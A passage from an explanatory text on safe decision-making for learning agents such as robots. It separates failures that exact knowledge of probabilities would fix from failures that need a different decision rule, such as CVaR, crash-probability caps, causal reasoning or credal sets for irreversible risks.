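One way to sort these failures is by whether an agent would still choose badly if it knew every probability and every amount of damage exactly. Unrecorded crashes, overlooked correlations and badly calibrated predictions would then stop being a problem. The difference between one long stay in a forbidden zone and several short ones would also stop being a problem if the damage depended on duration. To handle accumulation, the agent only has to total the harm correctly over the robot's working life. It can avoid the discounting problem by using undiscounted probabilities when it compares routes.

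The averaging agent would enter the hazard belt even with perfect knowledge. Someone who can't tolerate a single crash needs a different rule, such as CVaR or a cap on the total probability of a crash, or a damage figure that reflects how much the crash would really harm them. The two drugs also remain tied when both survival rates are known to be exactly 80%. Choosing between them requires a rule that considers causes and an assumption about what would have happened otherwise, which outcome data alone can't establish.

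It is harder to tell whether irreversible losses call for better estimates or a different decision rule. An agent that already knew which states were deadly could avoid them without a special rule, but a new agent may be destroyed while learning which ones they are. Better estimates from a mentor, a simulation or other robots would help. Until the agent has them, it needs a rule for acting without them, such as relying on credal sets or leaving dangerous exploration to someone who knows the environment.
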